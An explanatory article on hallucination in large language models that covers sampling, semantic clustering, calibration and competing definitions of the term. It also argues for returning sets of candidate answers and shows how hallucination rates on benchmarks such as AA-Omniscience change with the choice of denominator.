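# Hallucination in large language models: definitions, measurement, and the case for returning a set of answers

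## How a language model answers a question and what it can return

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often answer factual questions with statements that sound right but are false. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, though they disagree about which errors the word should cover. Newer models make fewer of them, but all models still make some, so anyone who builds a question-answering system has to decide what it should return when the model may be wrong. The system can give its best single answer anyway, decline to answer, return a short list of candidates chosen so that a right one is probably among them, or give one vaguer answer that is less likely to be wrong. Which of these makes sense depends partly on how a model produces an answer.

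### Probabilities and samples

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare the resulting model to autocomplete. The model should spell correctly, but it may finish a sentence about someone's birthday with a made-up date if that birthday never appeared in the training text. Later training makes the model follow instructions but doesn't change the underlying operation, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, describes as predicting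 plausible continuations rather than looking up verified facts.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *s* the response and *s<sub>i</sub>* its *i*-th token. A chatbot typically writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities, so the user sees one of a vast number of possible responses. Sampling means drawing several responses to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At low temperature, they stick to the most likely tokens. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten responses at temperature 1 to see how much the answers varied, and one at temperature 0.1 as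 an estimate of the model's best answer. A system that returns a single answer usually aims for something like that best answer, the response to which the model gives the highest probability.

Sampling a model repeatedly can show answers that a single sample misses. In the work of Farquhar and colleagues, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the right protein variant as the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes named a wrong one. In other cases, every sampled answer is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

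In a made-up example, a researcher asks a model twenty times what year the town of Harrowmere opened its public library. The correct answer is 1904, and the responses include four different years.

| Year given | Samples (of 20) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 9 | 45% |
| 1904 (right) | 6 | 30% |
| 1899 | 3 | 15% |
| 1911 | 2 | 10% |

These twenty responses form the candidate pool, from which a system can choose what to return. A user who asks once, at the same temperature, has roughly a 45% chance of seeing 1901 and a 30% chance of seeing 1904. If the system always returns the most likely answer, the user will probably see 1901 every time. The pool can also miss answers that the model could give. If the model gives some fifth year a probability of 2%, that year has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in twenty draws (0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67).

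### Grouping answers by meaning

The table leaves out a step, because models rarely reply with a bare year every time. One response might be "1904", another "It opened in 1904", and a third "The Harrowmere library opened its doors in 1904". Each string has its own probability, and a program that counted them as different answers would find far more disagreement than there is. Researchers therefore sort the samples into semantic clusters, which are groups of responses that mean the same thing. The probability of a cluster is the sum of the probabilities of its phrasings. If the three strings above had probabilities of 0.14, 0.10 and 0.06, and the model had no other way of phrasing that answer, 1904 would have a total probability of 0.30.

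Farquhar and colleagues put two responses in the same cluster when each entails the other in the context of the question. Their program takes the responses one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster when none match. They used a second language model, GPT-3.5, to check for entailment. Counting the members of each cluster worked about as well as weighting the clusters by token probabilities. Counting is useful because companies that sell access to models often don't provide those probabilities.

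Sorting answers by meaning involves judgment. One of Farquhar and colleagues' questions asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998, and others just 1998. The year alone does not entail the full date, so the program split the answers into two clusters and counted the difference as uncertainty, though most readers would say they agree. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic clusterings with a human's. Several common methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match. These scores are good but leave room for mistakes of this kind.

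As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out, hard clustering also cannot register that answers are related unless they are equivalent, whereas methods that work with degrees of similarity can. For the Harrowmere library, 1901 and 1904 fall in separate clusters and count as no closer to each other than 1901 and 1650 would. Clustering therefore discards the fact that all twenty samples fall within thirteen calendar years, which would be useful to someone who wanted a rough date.

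### Deciding whether an answer is right

Clustering compares responses with one another, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. To decide whether a response is correct, researchers use a grader, which is a rule, a person or another model that compares the response with a reference answer that the test's makers recorded as correct. A response is admissible if the grader accepts it. Graders are mainly useful in testing, because a user with a real question normally has no reference answer.

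The simplest grader is exact match, which accepts a response only if its text is the same as the reference. It rejects "the answer is 35" when the reference is "35". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also warns that a response may fail to match only because the reference list lacks a valid answer. Most recent tests use a language model as the grader. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the widely used SimpleQA test, provides a template for the grading model to label each response correct, incorrect or not attempted.

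Model graders do well on short, exact answers. On exam questions with whole-number answers, the model grader in *KCSAT-ML* (2026) agreed with rule-based grading on 99.31% of the runs from which the rules could extract an answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports between 98% and 100% agreement with a human annotator on several types of factual questions. Model graders are less reliable when answers are true but imprecise. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, the grader and humans agreed on only 88.3% of answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader rejected answers that humans accepted, some of which were factually consistent but underspecified.

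Whether an answer counts as correct depends a good deal on how the reference answer is written. For numerical questions, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) includes an accepted range in the reference, so 119,000 can count as correct when the recorded figure is 120,000. If the reference for the Harrowmere question allowed any year from 1900 to 1908, 1901 would be admissible. From here on, we assume that the grader accepts only 1904.

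### What a share of 45% means

**The share of samples that give an answer need not equal the probability that the answer is right.** The share measures how consistently the model produces the answer. Nine samples in twenty gave 1901, a share of 45%, but the probability that 1901 is right could be higher or lower. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, note that a model can return the same answer in every sample and be wrong every time.

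When the two quantities match, the model is calibrated. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* takes the standard comparison from the statistician Dawid. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply the idea to semantic clusters. If a model is calibrated, then across all the questions on which the largest cluster holds 70% of the samples, that cluster is right 70% of the time. Because calibration is measured across many questions, no single answer can confirm or refute it. A perfectly calibrated model would still be wrong on 55 of every 100 questions like the Harrowmere one.

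Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations, with fifty samples per question, and found that nearly all base models (those with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered without working through steps first. In their explanation, a model that put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time could predict its training text better by shifting some of that probability elsewhere, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. Training that rewards a model for responses people like has no such correction, and many of the instruction-trained models in the same experiments were overconfident. Models can also be underconfident. On grade-school arithmetic problems, when base models reasoned step by step, their most frequent answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

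Chatbot users mostly deal with instruction-trained models, so the overconfident case matters more to them. Wang and colleagues sampled five commercial models fifty times per question. For Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, the most frequent answer made up 83.5% of the samples on average and was right on 48.2% of the 4,290 questions they could cluster and grade. Part of such a gap arises because the most frequent answer probably owes some of its share to chance, so that share overstates its true probability. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by choosing the most frequent answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. Claude's calibration error on SimpleQA fell only from 0.353 to 0.345, so nearly all of the gap came from the model repeating wrong answers. Developers can train models to reduce this overconfidence, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026)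 describes a method that rewards a model when agreement among its samples goes with correctness.

Calibration data are questions with known answers that a designer sets aside to adjust a system before using it on new questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used 1,000 such trials to rescale GPT-4o's probabilities, then checked on separate questions that the rescaled probabilities predicted which answers were right. A designer who wants to return sets of answers uses calibration data to choose the threshold that a candidate must pass to enter the set. The model itself need not be calibrated for this, because if its shares are too high, the designer can see that from the known answers and adjust the threshold.

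### Four things to return

Given the twenty Harrowmere samples, a system could return any of these:

- "1901"
- "I don't know"
- {1901, 1904}
- "in the first years of the twentieth century"

The single answer is "1901", which comes from the largest cluster. The user gets the kind of answer the question asked for, a year to copy into an essay or pass to another program, but the year is wrong. The answer doesn't show that eleven of the twenty samples disagreed, or that 1904 came second. Real systems also leave out signs of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 article opens with three chatbots' explanations of what "PGGB" stands for. The expansions were unrelated and all wrong, and no chatbot said that it did not know.

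If the model answers "I don't know", which is an abstention, the user avoids a false date and has a reason to look elsewhere. However, the user sees none of the sampled dates, including the right year, which turned up six times. The user also cannot tell whether the samples were split among a few nearby years, as they were here, or gave twenty unrelated dates.

The prediction set {1901, 1904} contains the right year and shows the user that there is doubt and where it lies. The user still has to find out which year is right, perhaps by visiting the town archive. The bare set also omits the nine-to-six split between its members and the two years that the system left out, which account for a quarter of the samples. The other 75% of the samples fall within the set, but this figure is again a measure of agreement, not the chance that the set contains the right year. Methods that guarantee such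 a chance rely on calibration data. A set also needs a grader that checks whether at least one member is admissible, because ordinary graders penalize lists. For example, *SealQA* (2025) instructs its grader to mark "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect for the names of Barack Obama's children because one name is wrong.

The answer "in the first years of the twentieth century" is true, and because it is a single statement, the user does not have to choose between alternatives. It is enough for someone who wants to know whether the library is older than the First World War, but no better than an abstention for someone filling in a date field. It also loses information from the samples, because it includes 1902 and 1903, which appeared in no sample, and does not show that two particular years stood out.

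Papers differ on how to grade vague answers. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) labels a response too vague to make a factual claim "not attempted", the same label it gives "I don't know". *SimpleVQA* (2025), a test with questions about images, also gives that label to "over 3000 meters" where the reference is 3,518, on the grounds that the phrase neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) treats the low marks that such answers receive as a grading fault, because a less specific answer can be fully correct and a grader that has only the reference will miss this.

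## What counts as a hallucination

If a model says the Harrowmere library opened in 1901, when it actually opened in 1904, most people would call the answer a hallucination. Some researchers would first want to know whether the model learned that date from its training text, gives the same date every time, or expressed any doubt. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, report that researchers disagree about whether the word is apt and how to define it for measurement, which makes studies hard to compare. Depending on the definition, a prediction set with one right year and two wrong ones may contain two hallucinations or none.

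### Unsupported by a document, or false about the world

In computer vision, "hallucination" once meant something useful, filling in missing detail in an image, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Researchers working on summaries and translations later used the word for a kind of error.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, say that a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it is not supported by the source document. Under this definition, a true statement can be a hallucination. One system, summarizing a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign for mayor of London, added that the election was in 2016. The year was right, but the article did not mention it. Maynez and colleagues call such an addition a factual hallucination and consider it acceptable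 if it improves the summary.

In 2020 the difference between "unsupported" and "false" rarely mattered in practice. Annotators in one study found hallucinations in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries they checked, and over 90% of the information that came from outside the article was wrong. However, the pretrained models in the study had the largest share of correct additions, so unsupported statements will probably be true more often as models learn more.

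A question like the Harrowmere one comes with no document. Ji and colleagues define hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and they observe that question-answering researchers treat world knowledge as the source. On that reading, an unfaithful answer is a false one.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to cover both uses. An evaluator first specifies a reference world, which could be a document, a database or the real world, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. A response contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. Suppose a user supplies a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address is false if the reference world is the passage, but true if it is the real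 world.

This definition does not fully match the older one. If a claim adds a true detail that the document leaves out, Maynez and colleagues would count it as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues would mark it "unknown", and not automatically a hallucination, because the document neither confirms nor contradicts it.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but they draw the line in different places.

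| Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misrepresents information in the document | Adds information that a reader could not infer from the document |
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens* | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Inconsistent with the training data, and the input does not settle it |
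| Kalai and colleagues | Contradicts the user's prompt | Contradicts the training data or reality |

The same error can therefore be intrinsic under one definition and extrinsic under another. When a summary adds a detail that the document does not mention, the addition is extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues and for Ji and colleagues, but intrinsic under the wording in HalluLens, a benchmark from Meta. The answer "1901", given without any document, is extrinsic for Kalai and colleagues. In the question-answering research that Ji and colleagues describe, it is intrinsic because it contradicts world knowledge. Definitions differ even between papers that share authors, since Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and Pascale Fung co-wrote both the 2022 survey and HalluLens.

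Kalai and colleagues give an example of an intrinsic error that doesn't involve a document. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the prompt shows that there is only one D.

### Not grounded in the training data

Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality. Factuality is agreement with the world, while hallucination is inconsistency with what the model had access to, either in training or in the input. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. By the end of 2024 that answer was false, because Paris had hosted the Games, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, a user supplies a document placing the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the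 document. The answer "Paris" is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

One argument for this definition is that the training data are a fixed body of text, while people may dispute what is true about the world. The remedies also differ. A model that abstains when it lacks knowledge will hallucinate less but won't know more, whereas search results can give it facts it never learned. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction and sorts existing benchmarks by the definition each one uses.

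The main difficulty is that outsiders rarely know what a model trained on. HalluLens works around this by asking about Wikipedia articles, which Bang and colleagues assume most leading models have seen, and about things that do not exist. The definition is also lenient, because a claim supported anywhere in the training data does not count as a hallucination, and web text supports many falsehoods. By contrast, when a model reproduces someone's email address from its training data, Ji and colleagues' survey treats that as a form of hallucination because the address does not appear in the input.

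### Plausible and confident falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which excludes misspellings and other errors that do not look like facts. They note that if the training data contained no errors, every false statement would also be ungrounded, because true text cannot support a false claim. Real training data contain errors, so a misconception learned from them is a hallucination if the term means a falsehood, but not if it means an ungrounded statement. Their proofs use only an abstract set of errors, which for hallucinations consists of plausible responses containing one or more falsehoods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains that this avoids having to rule on edge cases, such as responses with several vague claims. That is reasonable for a theorem, but it leaves unsettled how to classify a prediction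 set, which is a similar edge case.

Other researchers restrict the word to confident errors. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call an error a hallucination only if it comes without appropriate qualification. They describe a suitably hedged error as "a hypothesis offered for consideration". The hedge must reflect the model's uncertainty about that particular answer, so "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. If a model hedged every answer equally, its hedges would not help users judge which answers to trust.

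In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. They examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

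The labels in Kim and colleagues' experiments do not quite match their definition, because each label applies to a question rather than a single response. They ask a model each question in 30 paraphrases, with varying instructions and sampling settings. Suppose the model's original response is a confident but wrong "1901", none of its other responses gives the right year, and one of them is "I don't know". The question is then labelled as expressed uncertainty, so the 1901 response does not count as a hallucination, even though a user who saw only that response would have had no warning.

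### Confabulation

Farquhar and colleagues study a narrower class of errors, which they call confabulations. A confabulation is a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in sampling. Their example is the changing answers about sotorasib. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a misconception, on the grounds that these have different causes. The restriction suits their method, which measures disagreement between samples and so cannot detect an error that all the samples share.

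Kim and colleagues define "confabulation" differently, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They use it for a confident error that no paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting corrects. If one of these changes does produce the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two" although they know the ark was Noah's.

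Under these two usages:

- A model that names the right sotorasib target on some runs and the wrong one on others is confabulating for Farquhar and colleagues, but has a semantic illusion for Kim and colleagues.
- A model that gives the same wrong year however anyone asks is confabulating only for Kim and colleagues.
- A model that gives a different wrong birthday each time, and never the right one, is confabulating for both.

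*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* follows Farquhar and colleagues, and "confabulation" has their meaning from here on.

### The case for "bullshit"

Some philosophers reject the word "hallucination" because a person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, whereas a language model answering a question perceives nothing. They prefer "bullshit", in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it. According to *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true or what the audience believes, but wants to hide the bullshitting. For example, a politician might tell a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true.

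Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true, because to the extent that it intends anything, it intends to produce convincing humanlike text. The article warns that a misleading word will lead people to misunderstand the technology. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, go further and argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong thing to compare them with.

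The term "bullshit" has some merit as a warning about how models work, but it is no use for counting errors because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. It also implies indifference to truth, which less clearly describes a model that developers have trained further to answer correctly and to match its confidence to its accuracy. A defender of the term could reply that in this case the developers care about truth and the model still does not.

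### Six test cases

The definitions are easier to compare on the same examples. Only the true addition involves a supplied document.

- **Learned misconception:** many web pages say that the Harrowmere library opened in 1901, and the model repeats this.
- **Repeated error:** no training text gives a date, but the model answers 1911 on every run.
- **Lucky guess:** no training text gives a date and the model's answers vary, but this time it says 1904.
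- **Outdated fact:** asked who runs the library, the model names someone who retired after its training data ended.
- **True addition:** asked to summarize a town guide that does not mention the opening date, the model correctly adds 1904, which it learned in training.
- **Hedged falsehood:** no training text gives a date, the model's answers vary, and it says, "I'm not sure, but it may have been 1901."

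In the table, "yes" means the case counts as a hallucination or, in the last two rows, as confabulation or bullshit. A dash means the definition applies only to cases with a document, and this case has none. Many verdicts are inferred from a definition's wording.

| Definition | Learned misconception | Repeated error | Lucky guess | Outdated fact | True addition | Hedged falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
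| Unsupported by the document (Maynez and colleagues) | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Unfaithful to the source (Ji and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| False, with the real world as reference (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Inconsistent with training data or input (Bang and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
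| Confident error (Yona and colleagues; Kim and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Confabulation (Farquhar and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Bullshit (Scientific American) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the six cases is definitely a confabulation, because none is a plain, unhedged error that changes between runs. The original Harrowmere answer of 1901 is a confabulation, since other samples gave 1904.

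Some definitions of hallucination judge whether an answer is correct, and others judge where it came from, so they can classify a lucky guess differently. Suppose a model guesses the year 1904 and is right. Under the HalluLens definition, the model still hallucinated because nothing in its training supported the date, and it may well give a wrong one next time. Yona and colleagues would not call the guess a hallucination, but they would want the model to hedge it because its answers vary.

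The definitions are least helpful on hedged claims. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as confident or overconfident, which would exclude a hedged error, but their formal set of errors includes any plausible response containing a falsehood. Liu and colleagues explicitly distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", and they leave the latter outside their framework unless the model says something falsifiable, such as that X is 70% likely.

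For someone building a question-answering system, the strongest reason to define hallucination by whether an answer is true is that models can learn misconceptions from their training data. If a model gives a wrong date, the user is misinformed whether or not that date appeared in the training data.

### Asserting an answer and listing it

These definitions fit single answers better than prediction sets, so applying them to sets takes some interpretation. Suppose a system returns {1899, 1901, 1904} for the Harrowmere question, and one of these years is correct. If the system asserts each year as true, it makes three claims, two of them false. If it lists the years as possible answers, it makes one true claim, that the correct year is among the three.

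A statistical guarantee is another kind of claim, because it describes the method rather than any particular set. For example, the guarantee might be that sets built in this way contain a right answer for 90% of questions. This can be true even when a particular set contains only wrong years.

Under the definitions based on falsehood, whether a set of answers counts as a hallucination depends on how the evaluator reads its members. If each member is an assertion, any set with two different years contains a falsehood, because the library opened only once. Adding a second year therefore guarantees a hallucination, even if that year is the right one. The SealQA grader uses this reading when it rejects a list of names because one of them is wrong. If the members are possibilities, Liu and colleagues' rule about keeping "true" and "likely true" apart applies, and the set is false only if none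 of its members is right.

The same ambiguity arises with documents. If a town guide gives 1904 as the year the library opened, a reader can infer that it opened in 1899, 1901 or 1904. Maynez and colleagues do not count anything a reader can infer from the document as a hallucination, so this answer is not one under their definition. But their annotators marked individual stretches of text, and an annotator could easily mark "1899" and "1901" as hallucinations.

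A listed candidate closely resembles the hypothesis that Yona and colleagues have in mind, so a set with several members would usually not count as a confident error. Their objection to uniform hedging still applies, because the user can't tell which questions are hard if a system always returns five candidates. Returning more candidates when the system is less certain gives the user that information. A set with only one member contains no hedge, and the user will probably read it as an ordinary answer.

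The HalluLens definition compares an answer with the training data, so it makes no difference whether the set contains the right year. If web pages in the training data support each of the three years, none of the years is a hallucination. If no training text gives a date, all three are, including 1904.

Returning a set of answers has a clear effect on confabulation. Answers that used to vary between runs now appear together, and a set that stays the same across runs and contains the correct answer, 1904, is neither wrong nor arbitrary. Sets don't help with a repeated error, because if every sample gives 1911, the set is {1911}. The charge of bullshit also still applies, at least to the model, but it is weaker against a designer who has used calibration data to decide which candidates to include, since that designer cares whether the answers are right.

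Whether returning sets reduces hallucination depends on the definition. In a hypothetical test, a system answers 100 questions that each have one right answer. When it gives its best single answer to each question, without hedging, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. When it returns sets instead, 50 contain only the right answer, 40 contain the right answer and at least one wrong one, and 10 contain only wrong answers. Three of those last 10 sets contain a single answer.

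| What counts as a hallucination | Single answers | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong candidate (members asserted) | 40 | 50 |
| No right candidate (members listed) | 40 | 10 |
| A lone wrong candidate with no sign of doubt | 40 | 3 |

Depending on what counts as a hallucination, the same sets raise the number of hallucinations by a quarter or cut it by more than 90%. The lower counts also don't measure how useful the sets are. A system that answered the Harrowmere question with every year from 1800 to 2000 would be sure to include the right one, but nobody would learn anything from the answer. A count of hallucinations in listed sets is therefore informative only alongside the size of the sets.

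Whether a set of answers counts as a list of possibilities or as an assertion depends on what the user sees. "It opened in 1899, 1901 or 1904" is a list of possibilities. But if a program prints only the first year in a date field, the system has asserted 1899, whatever its designer intended.

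## How hallucination is measured

People who define a hallucination as a wrong answer can still report very different hallucination rates for the same model, depending on whether they divide the number of wrong answers by all the questions in the test, the questions the model tried to answer, or the questions it did not answer correctly. The choice of denominator can change which of two models looks more reliable.

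### One set of answers, several rates

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions with reference answers. On a benchmark of *N* questions, a model gets *c* right, *p* partly right and *i* wrong, and abstains on the remaining *a*. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses these counts to define accuracy, a hallucination rate and a net score. The table shows these three measures and two other rates based on the same counts, for two models on 1,000 questions. Model A gets 540 right and 405 wrong and abstains on 55. Model B gets 430 right and 331 wrong and abstains on 239. Neither gives partly right answers.

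| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $c/N$ | 54.0% | 43.0% |
| Wrong over all questions | $i/N$ | 40.5% | 33.1% |
| Wrong over attempted questions | $i/(c+p+i)$ | 42.9% | 43.5% |
| Wrong over questions not answered correctly | $i/(p+i+a)$ | 88.0% | 58.1% |
| Net score | $100\,(c-i)/N$ | 13.5 | 9.9 |

"Wrong over all questions" is the chance that a question from the test gets a false answer. "Wrong over attempted questions" is the chance that an answer is false when the model gives one. The fourth row covers only the questions the model fails to answer correctly, and shows the share where it says something false instead of abstaining or answering in part. Jackson and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate.

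By that measure, A does far worse than B, even though a slightly smaller share of its answers is wrong (42.9%, compared with 43.5% for B). A user who has just received an answer therefore has slightly more reason to trust it if it came from A. A rarely abstains, so nearly all its failures are wrong answers, which raises its rate on the first measure. But it also answers more questions correctly, which lowers the share of its answers that are wrong.

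The proportions are close to the first AA-Omniscience scores of two models from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview (A) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (B). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest of the 40 models tested at the time. Only four models scored above zero, so the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first despite a hallucination rate of 88%.

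Dividing by the questions not answered correctly means that a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more answers. Suppose model B learns the answers to 139 of the questions on which it used to abstain, and nothing else changes. It now has 569 right answers and 100 abstentions, and still has 331 wrong answers. Its wrong answers fall from 43.5% to 36.8% of attempted questions, but its hallucination rate in Jackson and colleagues' sense rises from 58% to 77%, because there are fewer abstentions in the denominator.

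A model can have a low rate of this kind and still give more wrong answers than right ones. In 2025 Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lower rates, and an accuracy of 16%. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84% of questions, or about 22% of the total, which is roughly 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. Its hallucination rate was low because it abstained a lot.

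The other measures can also mislead. A model that answers only one question in a thousand, and gets it right, has no wrong answers among the questions it attempted. A model that always abstains has no wrong answers among all questions, and its net score is zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a score of zero would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. The net score also assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, which is a choice about how much to reward abstention rather than a fact about the model.

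For most purposes, reporting the counts is best, because readers can use *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* to work out every rate in the table. A single percentage can't be compared with other results if its denominator is missing.

### Short factual questions

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, has more than 4,000 questions. Each stands alone and has one short, indisputable answer that should not change over time. The grader has no label for a partly right answer.

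These features make responses easy to grade, but they also make the answers easy to look up. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA when it could search the web. The test's makers estimated that about 3% of its questions are faulty, so scores with search have little room to improve. Without search, SimpleQA still distinguishes between models. Claude Opus 4.6's most frequent answer, for example, was right on fewer than half of the questions that Wang and colleagues graded.

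Models cannot use search when they take AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings, made the first version in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on language models wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than the subject.

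The grader gives each answer one of four labels. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The answer "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, while "28.0" is incorrect. A partly correct answer counts in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator. A model can therefore lower its rate by rounding when it is unsure of the exact figure, as long as the rounded figure is right.

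The prompt before each AA-Omniscience question instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong. A chatbot without that instruction may guess more often. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to make the test hard enough. Only an expert would be likely to answer these questions, so a model's error rate on them will usually be much higher than on everyday questions.

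### Scores in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and covers the same number of topics as before. According to its methodology, the company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Version 1.1 also uses a newer grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions are harder, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2025.

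The next table gives scores from the start of November 2026, taken from Artificial Analysis' results page for the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and its 28 October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before answering. Figures marked "≈" are calculated from the published ones with the formulas above and may be off by a few points because of rounding.

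| Model | Net score | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 58% | ≈5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 48% | ≈2% | 4% |

Models have improved a lot since late 2025, when the best net score was 13 on an easier set of questions. Google's models changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly every question, while the two Gemini 4 models in the table abstain on many or answer them only in part.

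Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but of every 100 questions, Fable gets about 20 more right than Argon and about 20 more wrong. These differences cancel out in the net score, so it is no help in choosing between the models. Someone who can easily check each answer would probably prefer Fable, while someone who will act on the answers unchecked, where a mistake has serious consequences, should prefer Argon.

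A news article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), gives the model a rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, where Artificial Analysis gives 11%. Counting wrong answers as a share of all questions would lower Carbon's rate to about 4.6%, or nearly 4.4% with the most favourable rounding, so a change of denominator doesn't quite explain the gap.

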